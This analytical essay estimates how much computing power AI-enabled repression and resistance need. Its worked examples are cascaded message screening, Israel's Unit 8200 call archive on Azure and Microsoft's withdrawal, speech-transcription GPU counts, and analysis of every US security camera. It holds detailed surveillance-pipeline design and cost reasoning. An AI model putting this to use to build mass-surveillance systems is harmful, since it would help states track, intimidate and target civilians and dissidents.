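# How Much Computing Power Political Repression Needs, and How Much Resistance Needs

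## What computing power buys a regime and its opponents

Political repression covers everything a state does to stop people from opposing it, from watching and censoring them to jailing and killing them. States did all of this long before they had computers, but it took a lot of labour, because people had to open letters, listen to calls and keep files. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of that work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems that governments have deployed for policing, surveillance and war, in countries from the United States to China. It argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices rather than creating them, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

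The fear is entrenchment, in which a ruler or regime becomes so secure that ordinary means such as elections, courts, mass protest or a revolt among its own officials can no longer remove it. Cheap surveillance could help a regime spot opponents before they organise and rule with fewer policemen and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. Opponents also use computers to encrypt their messages, archive footage of abuses and try to keep spyware off their phones.

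### Chips, models and tokens

Compute is the processing power of computer chips. It can be measured in chips, in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in rental cost. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images on screens. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

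Training builds a model once, at great cost, by running enormous amounts of text, images or sound through it and adjusting it along the way. Inference runs the finished model on each new item, such as a message, a photograph or a recorded call. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier compute means the very large clusters of chips that train and run them. Much useful AI does not need frontier compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that some specialised systems do impressive work with far less compute than frontier systems, and lists "narrow" models with dangerous abilities among the things that controls on compute would miss.

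Training an AI model may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND said in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Anyone who has the file can use the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, beyond the developer's control. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and customers send it requests.

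Models process text and images in tokens, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. A token of English text is about three quarters of a word. Disk storage is priced per byte per month, and one byte holds roughly one letter of English.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI and repression often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does repression need a lot of compute? This is about quantity: how many chips a state must buy or rent to process what its people say and do.
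- Does it need the best models? A state might need a great many chips to transcribe every phone call and still do the job with a speech model several years old. Breaking into one well-defended phone could take few chips and the best model in the world.
- Does it need others to have neither? A censor's filter works just as well if the neighbouring country has a better one. An attack on somebody's software may fail if the target has the same tools.

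Evidence on one question is of little use in answering the others. If surveillance turns out to need a great many chips, that is a reason to limit how many a regime can buy. It does not show that the regime needs the newest model, and it is a weak argument for anyone else to hold a lead in frontier AI.

### What a task costs

For the question of quantity, a short formula goes a long way:

$$\text{cost per day} = N \times t \times p \;+\; B \times s$$

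Here $N$ is the number of items a day, $t$ the tokens (or seconds of audio) in each item, $p$ the price per token (or per second), $B$ the bytes in storage, and $s$ the price of storing one byte for a day.

If people in a hypothetical country sent 100 million text messages a day, each 50 tokens long, they would produce 5 billion tokens a day. A capable model at an assumed $10 per million tokens would process them for $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. A small model at $0.10 per million would do it for $500 a day. The lower price is realistic, since Epoch AI's 2025 compilation of prices lists the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B at $0.10 as early as July 2024.

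The small model will make more mistakes, so a police ministry would do better to use both. In a cascade, the small model screens everything and passes only a share $f$ to the capable one. If their prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the bill is $N \times t \times (p_1 + f\,p_2)$. With $f$ at 1 percent, the small model costs $500 a day and the capable one, which reads a million messages, costs another $500. The total is $1,000, compared with $50,000 for running the capable model on everything. The saving depends heavily on $f$. At 10 percent, the bill is $5,500.

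A cascade sacrifices some accuracy because the better model never sees the messages that the cheap model wrongly lets through. If the cheap model catches 80 percent of what the ministry wants, the whole cascade catches at most 80 percent. That may be fine for a regime that wants people to feel watched, but much less so for one hunting a particular organiser. Regimes will also need human reviewers for longer than the cost of computing suggests. Suppose the capable model reads a million messages a day and flags one in a hundred. Officers then have 10,000 to review each day, which at two minutes each is a full shift for about 42 of them.

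These calculations leave out the model's reply and the instructions sent with every message. A 200-token instruction would multiply all the compute figures by five. Models that reason at length before they answer add far more. Heim gives the example of a model that used to take one second to answer a query and now takes ten, occupying the chips for the whole time. So $t$ depends on the model and the task as well as the length of the message.

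Storing text is almost free. At about 200 bytes each, the country's 100 million daily messages fill 20 gigabytes, and keeping a full year of them costs roughly $150 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. Video takes far more space. A single camera recording at two megabits per second produces about 22 gigabytes a day, slightly more than all the messages combined.

### Fixed-size tasks and contests

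Screening those messages is a fixed-size task because the population determines their volume, so the compute a state needs doesn't depend on how much anyone else has. If the price of the necessary capability falls tenfold, so does the cost of screening, and a state that can afford the task this year can afford it more easily next year. Heim made the general point in the ChinaTalk interview that any given capability becomes easier to get over time, which makes it hard to base national security policy on denying one.

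A contest is a task whose outcome depends on having more or better compute than an opponent, such as attacking or defending software. In a crude model, success depends on the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's. When the price of compute halves, both sides can buy twice as much, so the ratio doesn't change. In Heim's version, a developer with ten times its competitor's compute has in effect ten times as many AI workers.

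The quality of AI matters in a contest as well as the quantity, and the best quality has been getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the best available model on a fixed set of test problems costs 3 to 18 times more each year, even though the price of any given score drops quickly. For example, if inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times more than before. Spending at the top is far greater than the invented ministry's $1,000 a day. The AI company Anthropic's bill for chips and data centres was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

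A task can change from one kind to the other. People who know that a filter is running may switch to slang, puns or pictures, and the censor then needs a better model. They can also flood the channel, which raises $N$. Conversely, a defender who finds and repairs the last serious flaw in a program turns a contest into a finished job, though software may never reach that state. The ratio model is only a starting point, but it explains why falling computing prices determine whether a state can afford to screen its people's messages, but not who wins a fight between two well-equipped sides.

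### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The most careful estimate comes from the same work by Gundlach and colleagues. They collected token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. This counts the whole cost of doing the task, so a model with a low price per token gets no credit if it uses many more tokens. They then fitted a regression of price on score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The fall in price at a constant score was:

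| Benchmark | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The headline estimate is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, but the software row is compatible with no fall. Including every model, instead of only the best value for money, lowers the factors to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

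For repression, the average rate at which prices fall matters less than how much that rate varies between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest science scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices for sorting messages by topic or transcribing speech probably fall at closer to the lower rate. The cost of the first stage of a cascade, already low, would then fall slowly, from $500 a day to about $300 after a year. The cost of the second stage would fall faster.

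Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that costs fall by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. In one of its examples, scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more in December, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or a little over 5 a year if that pace continued. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere, so the real fall may be slower. An older, much-repeated figure from Epoch AI's 2025 compilation is that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. It covered the price per token and ignored the growing number of tokens that newer models use, and Epoch AI no longer considers it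 ideal evidence.

All of these measurements stop at the end of 2025, and chips have since become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rents for the H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, had risen 40 percent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median posted rent for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, though the mix of chips and sellers behind each median changes from month to month. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware gets 30 percent cheaper a year and attributed about a threefold annual gain to better models and software. If that gain continued while rents rose 40 percent in a year, the cost of a fixed capability would still fall by about half. The cost therefore still appears to be falling, but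 how fast it fell in 2026 is uncertain.

### How far open and home-run models trail

A regime that cannot buy access to closed models, or a dissident who is afraid to send documents to one, depends on open-weight models. Epoch AI measured how far these trail the best models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

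Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. The first effect could be large. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

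The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, with earlier closed models and found it four to seven months behind in hacking. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A lag of this length means a short wait for a task of fixed size, but in a contest it could mean half a year in which one side finds flaws that the other side's tools miss.

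Running a model at home adds a further delay. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four general measures of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, and cautioned that the practical lag may be longer because small open models are more likely to be tuned to such tests. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman, who works on running AI locally, predicted that one such GPU would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 itself trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which puts the desktop about two years behind the frontier. That estimate combines a practitioner's guess with a measurement of one skill, but even with a two-year lag, an opposition group would have a machine that can transcribe, translate and sort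 testimony without sending it over a network the state controls.

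## Recording a population's phone calls: Israel's Unit 8200

Storing all of a population's phone calls is a task of fixed size, and the best-documented attempt comes from Israel. Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2025, +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. They interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. Most of what follows about the archive comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

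### From tens of thousands of suspects to everyone

Before the move to Azure, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. The unit also ran a system called "noisy message", which collected text messages and rated how dangerous each one was. A wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers the security services had never heard of, had persuaded Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, that watching known suspects was not enough. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

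The West Bank has about 3 million people and Gaza 2.3 million, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*, and Unit 8200 had concluded that the army's servers lacked the storage and computing power for all their calls. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

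Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were stored in Ireland and Israel. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Sources later told the Guardian that the call archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*.

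Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One source told the Guardian that when a target was in a crowded area, officers examined the calls of people nearby. In the West Bank, the archive often provided grounds for arrest, and sources also mentioned its use for blackmail, detention without trial and justifying killings after the fact. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

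Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The army first replied that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication it added that Microsoft had never stored or processed data for it. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings seven weeks later.

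### What the recordings take up

Dividing 11,500 terabytes by 200 million hours gives 57.5 megabytes an hour, or about 128 kilobits a second, which is the rate of uncompressed telephone sound (8,000 samples a second at 16 bits each). Someone therefore probably calculated the 200 million hours from the amount of data at that rate, possibly without anyone ever counting the calls. If the unit compressed its recordings, the same disks could hold many more hours.

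Phone networks compress speech heavily using a codec, a program that shrinks sound for transmission and restores it afterwards. The codec in older mobile networks uses at most 12.2 kilobits a second. At that rate, an hour of speech takes up 5.5 megabytes, and the 200 million hours would take up about 1,100 terabytes, a tenth of the reported total. A listener would hear almost no difference, because the calls had already passed through a similar codec.

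At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, which is close to the big clouds' list price for data in regular use, the archive costs:

| Version of the archive | Size | Rent per month | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 11,500 TB | $230,000 | $2.8 million |
| Same hours through a phone codec | 1,100 TB | $22,000 | $0.26 million |
| Tenfold growth, uncompressed | 115,000 TB | $2.3 million | $28 million |

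The table includes the last row because the unit's leaders hoped to multiply their data on Azure tenfold within a few years, according to the leaked documents. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Storing the reported amount of data for five years would cost about $14 million, and storing ten times as much would cost $138 million. Unless the unit was paying well above list price, Microsoft must have expected it to buy a lot of processing too.

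One source familiar with the project said that moving to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. A rough estimate of storage costs supports this. At $40 a terabyte, with half as many drives again for spare copies, the reported archive needs about $690,000 worth of hard drives, or three months' rent. Even if buildings, power and staff triple the bill, it pays for itself within nine months. Sariel seems to have chosen the cloud for other reasons. It offered capacity immediately, and an intelligence source said he used "cloud" and "Microsoft" as buzzwords to win a very large budget.

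The slogan about a million calls an hour probably described a peak or an ambition. Around the clock, that rate would mean 24 million calls a day, or 4.5 for every inhabitant. If both parties to each call were Palestinian, each person would average nine calls a day. At three minutes a call, the recordings would have filled 11,500 terabytes in under six months, yet the project had been running for more than three years. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, writes that the program was reportedly designed to analyse "millions of phone calls each day", perhaps a fifth of the slogan's rate.

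### Turning speech into text

Bulk recording of phone calls predates Azure. The Washington Post reported in 2014, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA could record every phone call in one foreign country and keep the recordings for 30 days. Analysts listened to fewer than 1 percent of them. At a million three-minute calls an hour, 30 days of recordings compressed with a phone codec would take up only about 200 terabytes. The NSA had too few people to listen to the calls, and the obvious remedy now is software that transcribes speech.

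Keeping the slogan's figure as a ceiling, a million calls of three minutes produce 50,000 hours of audio every hour. The number of GPUs needed is 50,000 divided by the model's speed, expressed as hours of audio transcribed per hour of running. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, measured such speeds for dozens of models, all on the same chip, an NVIDIA A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. That GPU dates from 2020, and newer ones are faster. They ran one test on short English clips and another on five other European languages, where most models were slower:

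| Open model | Languages | GPUs at its English speed | GPUs at its multilingual speed | Yearly rent at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet v3 | 25 | 15 (3,330 times real time) | 29 (1,720 times) | $0.3 million |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 52 | 340 (148 times) | 440 (113 times) | $4 million |
| Meta Omnilingual 7B v2 | 1,676 | 760 (66 times) | 2,360 (21 times) | $22 million |

The rent assumes that the chips are always busy and cost $1.06 per GPU-hour, the November 2026 median for the oldest group of GPUs in the rental index cited earlier. Constant use is realistic because transcription can wait until the small hours, when few people are on the phone. At a fifth of the slogan's rate, all the GPU counts and rents would be a fifth as large. An intelligence service can afford any of these rents. Even the largest covers a couple of thousand six-year-old chips, and all three models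 are free to download.

Parakeet v3, the fastest model, is of no use for Palestinian calls because it covers 25 European languages but not Arabic (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025, *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*). The realistic range for these calls therefore starts at hundreds of GPUs rather than fifteen. How well the slower models would do is also uncertain, because Srivastav and colleagues tested none of them on Arabic.

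Accuracy depends on the recording. It is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, drops or invents as a share of the words spoken. On the multilingual test, where much of the audio is people reading aloud, the three models scored between 4.4 and 5.1 percent. On long English recordings, including company earnings calls and interviews, Parakeet v3 had an error rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 6.3 percent on short English clips. At the higher rate, a three-minute call of perhaps 450 words would contain about 48 errors. Background noise on phone lines, people talking over each other and dialects that are rarely written down will push the rate higher.

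Part of the problem is the training data. Sekoyan and colleagues report that for most of Parakeet's languages, more than 95 percent of the speech came from European Parliament sessions, which sound little like a family phone call. Unit 8200's reported 200 million hours of audio would be about 300 times the 660,000 hours on which NVIDIA trained Parakeet v3, and they consist of ordinary people talking. NVIDIA also relied heavily on transcripts made by other models, so training does not require people to transcribe everything.

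Unit 8200 has reportedly developed a tool resembling ChatGPT and trained it to understand colloquial Arabic, using large quantities of intercepted Palestinian calls and text messages. +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the tool in March 2025, according to ScheerPost's *microsoft helping israel spy on millions of palestinians since 2021 report* (2025). A regime that records speakers of a minority language can therefore make up some of the shortfall in public models by itself. An outside group documenting abuses in the same dialect has no such recordings to train on.

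Processing the transcripts is cheap compared with making them. At 150 words a minute, a three-minute call comes to about 600 tokens, and 24 million calls a day to 14.4 billion. A small model at $0.10 per million tokens would process them for $1,440 a day. Doubling that would allow for Arabic, which usually takes more tokens per word than English. Transcription costs about $60,000 a day with the Meta model and about $11,000 with Qwen. Keeping only the transcripts would also solve the storage problem. At 100 kilobytes per hour of speech, transcripts of all 200 million hours would fit on a single 30-terabyte drive, but officers could no longer check a doubtful passage by listening to it.

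None of this touches calls made over end-to-end encrypted apps, which an interceptor on the network records only as noise.

### Who listens, and for what

Machines can reduce the listening, but somebody still has to decide what to do about a flagged call. Suppose people make five million calls a day, 50 of which concern a planned attack. A model catches 40 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Officers then receive 5,040 calls, about 250 hours of audio, which is a day's work for 31 people. Only one flagged call in 126 concerns an attack. If the model wrongly flags one call in a hundred, officers receive about 50,000 calls, the work takes more than 300 people, and only one flagged call in 1,250 concerns an attack. To reduce these false alarms, the officers need a better model or a better idea of what they are looking for, and extra GPUs would not help much.

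Deciding what counts as suspicious is difficult. One officer gave the example of hearing someone say "I want to become a martyr" and feeling reassured that the system would pick it up. But Palestinians commonly use "martyr" for anyone killed in the conflict, so a model that reacts to the word will flag many bereaved families. In a 2021 book, Sariel wrote of the 2015 attacks that an attacker sometimes does not know a day beforehand that he is going to attack. When there is no plan to record, a system meant to predict such attacks has to guess from mood, contacts and movements.

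Critics of the unit note that it gave no effective warning before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed about 1,200 people. Berger cites Ran Heilbrunn's argument in American Affairs that Unit 8200 had convinced itself that speech-to-text programs and Google Search could replace fluent Arabic. That is a fair criticism of how the unit worked, but it is weak evidence against the archive, because sources told the Guardian that the project at first concentrated on the West Bank. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew only after the attack.

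The archive is much more useful when officers start with a name. One officer said that when they want to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, they find the "excuse" in the archive, and that almost nobody there is "clean" by now. False alarms hardly matter for this, since the officers have already chosen the person and need only something usable. It also takes almost no compute. Divided evenly, 200 million hours of calls is about 38 hours per inhabitant. A single A100 could transcribe that in less than two hours, even with the slowest model in the table, for about $2 in rent.

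A state that has recorded everyone's calls can wait until someone becomes inconvenient, process that person's calls, and leave the rest on disk until models improve, so it does not need the hundreds or thousands of GPUs that live transcription requires. Intimidating people and finding pretexts to act against them takes mostly storage, while prevention requires running accurate models on every call.

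### Microsoft withdraws

Microsoft reviewed its Israeli contracts in May 2025 and said it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people. After the August investigation, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review and noted that its standard terms forbid storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft 2025). On September 25, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith 2025) that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions.

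Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that, besides storing audio, the army used Azure's AI services to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and texts, which it then compared with the output of its own targeting systems.

Smith's letter also shows how little a cloud company knows about its customers. Microsoft does not open customers' content, so the investigators worked from its own invoices, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that the company could not get itself. Without the leaks, the archive might well have stayed in Microsoft's cloud.

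By June 2026 Microsoft had published its final statement on the investigation, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The lawyers' findings had not changed. The company promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances abroad, periodic policy reviews, more staff training and a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. None of these steps involves looking at what customers store. The defence ministry still buys software, cloud services and AI, including translation, from Microsoft.

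### Whether a provider's refusal is a real obstacle

CBS News reported that sources had told the Guardian the recordings appeared to leave the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft acted, and that Unit 8200 planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army replied to questions about this. Moving 8,000 terabytes in five days takes a steady 150 gigabits a second, which a large data centre can manage. Other suppliers were available, since Amazon and Google, rather than Microsoft, had won the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Nimbus, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. The army also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the army from shifting the work to one of them, according to an Associated Press story republished as Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces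 Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

Berger writes that military officials told Israeli reporters the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. All Israel News cites an Israeli military journalist saying the same. The officials had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Globes, by contrast, warned that the block could harm national security.

There is now some evidence that Microsoft's refusal hampered the Israeli authorities. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the October 7 attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six phone recordings. One of its representatives told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked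 the cloud services that held them. The defence wants the court to stop authenticating the copies. This is one small outlet's account of one case, and it does not show that the backups were incomplete, since a backup can be good enough to listen to without being the original file a court asks for. But it suggests that refusal does more damage to a state that must prove things to an independent judge than to one that only wants to listen.

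Storage looks like a minor obstacle. If the 8,000 terabytes are uncompressed, a phone codec would shrink them to about 760, which fit on 26 large hard drives. Replacing the AI services takes more effort, because the unit would have to run open models on its own GPUs, and it would need several hundred of them to transcribe every call live. An army with Israel's engineers would have to buy the hardware and spend some months on the work. A poorer police force with no data centre and few programmers would find it much harder, particularly if several providers refused at once. An AI company's best model is harder for a government to replace than disk space.

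In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that human-rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting foreign cloud services to Israel, and that similar legislation was coming in the Netherlands, where much of the data ended up. Berger calls firms such as Microsoft "surveillance intermediaries", a term from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein for companies that stand between a state and the people it watches. Berger thinks they can be a useful check where courts defer to the security services, but warns that agencies may respond by avoiding private providers, especially foreign ones. If the source who compared the costs was right, Unit 8200 could do that for less than it was paying Microsoft, and no outside company could then refuse it service.

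## Analysing every camera in the United States, and what counter-surveillance costs

Unit 8200 could collect millions of people's calls from a few phone networks, but security cameras belong to millions of separate owners, and interpreting images takes far more computing than transcribing speech. In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that running an AI model over every camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He expected the price to fall so fast that the government could easily afford it by 2030.

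### The $30 billion estimate

Dwarkesh starts with 100 million cameras and takes a still frame from each one every ten seconds, or 8,640 frames a day. He counts 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he thinks buys a "pretty good" open model that handles images as well as text. Multiplying everything out gives

$$10^8 \times 8{,}640 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$0.10}{10^6} \times 365 \approx \$31.5 \text{ billion a year}$$

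That is 864 trillion tokens a day, 60,000 times as many as the transcripts of 24 million phone calls.

The same workload can also be measured in chips. Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and performs two operations per parameter for each token. Processing ten billion tokens a second would then take 160 billion billion operations a second. An H100 can perform about a million billion operations a second and might sustain 30 percent of that in practice, so the job would need about 530,000 of them. At an assumed $2 an hour each, renting them would cost roughly $9 billion a year, less than a third of Dwarkesh's figure. A government would still need half a million GPUs, whereas transcribing every Palestinian phone call live would take a couple of thousand at most.

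Dwarkesh expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the bill to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. He writes that by 2030 watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House. For that, costs would need to fall only 3.2-fold a year, which would take the bill from $30 billion to $300 million in four years. But even that rate may be too fast for a fairly easy task like describing what a camera shows. If costs fell 1.7-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the easiest science scores, the bill would still be nearly $4 billion in 2030 and would not reach $300 million until late 2034.

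### Cameras, tokens and frames

The estimated number of cameras is roughly right. The research firm IHS Markit counted 70 million surveillance cameras in the United States in 2018, one for every 4.6 people, according to CBS News, and forecast 85 million for 2021. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* forecasts 148 million for North America in 2030. Steady growth between those two forecasts would put the number at about 115 million in 2026, which is a little high for the United States alone because ABI's region is larger. China had 349 million cameras in 2018, and IHS Markit expected 567 million by 2021. At Dwarkesh's rates, running a model on footage from all 567 million would cost about $179 billion a year.

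The number of tokens per frame is much less certain. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, lists 70 tokens for a video frame at the default setting, which Google considers enough to describe most actions. A frame with dense text or small details takes 280, and a still image sent on its own takes 1,120. A sharper picture takes more tokens. The computer-vision company Roboflow puts a 4K frame at 2,304 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 4,977 for Anthropic's Claude.

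At 70 tokens a frame, the annual bill falls to $2.2 billion, excluding the instructions and the model's reply. Suppose the system sends one minute of footage at a time, as six frames with 200 tokens of instructions, and the model replies with a 50-token note. Output tokens often cost four times as much as input tokens. At that ratio, each minute costs the same as 820 input tokens, and the annual bill roughly doubles to $4.3 billion.

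Dwarkesh's ten-second interval suits shops and pavements better than roads. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a 30-metre view in about two seconds, so a frame every ten seconds would catch roughly one car in five. A pedestrian crossing the same view would appear in two frames.

| Version (100 million cameras) | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Dwarkesh's inputs | $31.5 billion |
| 280 tokens a frame | $8.8 billion |
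| 70 tokens a frame | $2.2 billion |
| 70 tokens a frame, in one-minute batches with instructions and a note | $4.3 billion |
| 1,000 tokens a frame, one frame a second | $315 billion |
| 1,000 tokens a frame, at $2 per million tokens | $631 billion |

The $2 in the last row is Roboflow's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's stronger models. The United States could pay for a cheap model to watch every camera, but using a strong one would cost most of what the country spends on defence.

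### Getting at the feeds

All of these prices apply only if the footage reaches a data centre, and most of it currently doesn't. In 2018 shops and other businesses had the most cameras in the United States, according to TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s*. City surveillance made up 4.5 times as large a share of cameras in China as in the United States. The two countries had almost the same number of cameras per person, but the Chinese state could watch far more of them without asking anyone's permission.

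In the past, many cameras could not send their pictures anywhere. Security Sales' *North American Security Camera Installed Base to Reach 62M in 2016* reported that only 17 percent of North American cameras were on a computer network in 2012, and IHS Markit predicted 34 percent by the end of 2016. The share is surely much higher now, but police still can't access a camera on a shop's own network until someone connects it to their system.

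Bandwidth would not be a constraint, because a 100-kilobyte picture every ten seconds is 80 kilobits a second, less than the uncompressed phone calls in Unit 8200's archive. Storage would be expensive only if the state kept everything. Storing thirty days of continuous video from 100 million cameras at two megabits a second would cost about $15.6 billion a year at cloud prices, but owners' recorders often store the footage already.

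Labour is a bigger cost. If connecting each camera took $50 worth of a technician's and a lawyer's time, connecting all of them would cost $5 billion. Some owners would refuse, and connecting their cameras would require legal work.

Dwarkesh argues that the law is a weak barrier, because Americans have no constitutional protection over data they share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider, and agencies can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. He overstates this a little, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a phone's long-term location records. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports the Court's 2026 ruling in Chatrie v. United States that obtaining someone's precise location history, however short the period, is a search that requires a warrant. Neither ruling clearly covers data that the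 police buy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close that gap, but it has come before several Congresses and has not become law. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media, in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), calls buying from contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

A government that wanted to watch everything would do best to buy access from a company that already had the cameras, the connections and its customers' consent.

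### Screening frames with a small detector

Most frames show an empty car park or a closed shop. If a small detector checked each frame for people or vehicles and passed 1 percent on to the larger model, Dwarkesh's cost estimate would fall from $31.5 billion to $315 million, and the number of H100s needed would fall from about half a million to about 5,300.

YOLOv8 nano, a widely used small detector, needs about 9 billion operations per image, roughly 1,800 times fewer than the large model uses on a 1,000-token frame. A phone processor can run it easily. Adding such a chip to each of 100 million cameras at an assumed $30 would cost $3 billion, or $600 million a year over five years, almost twice the cost of running the large model. Sending all the frames to a data centre and screening them there would be cheaper. An A100 processes about a thousand images a second with this detector, so 10,000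 of them could screen the frames from every camera for about $93 million a year, at the same rental price as in the phone-call estimate. On-camera chips make sense mainly where the connection is slow or expensive, or where the manufacturer includes them anyway.

With central screening, the system would cost about $410 million a year, less than 4 percent of the FBI's annual budget of roughly $11 billion. That is an even smaller share of the extra money, about $75 billion over four years, that a 2025 law gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Without screening, the system would cost $31.5 billion a year, about three times the FBI's budget.

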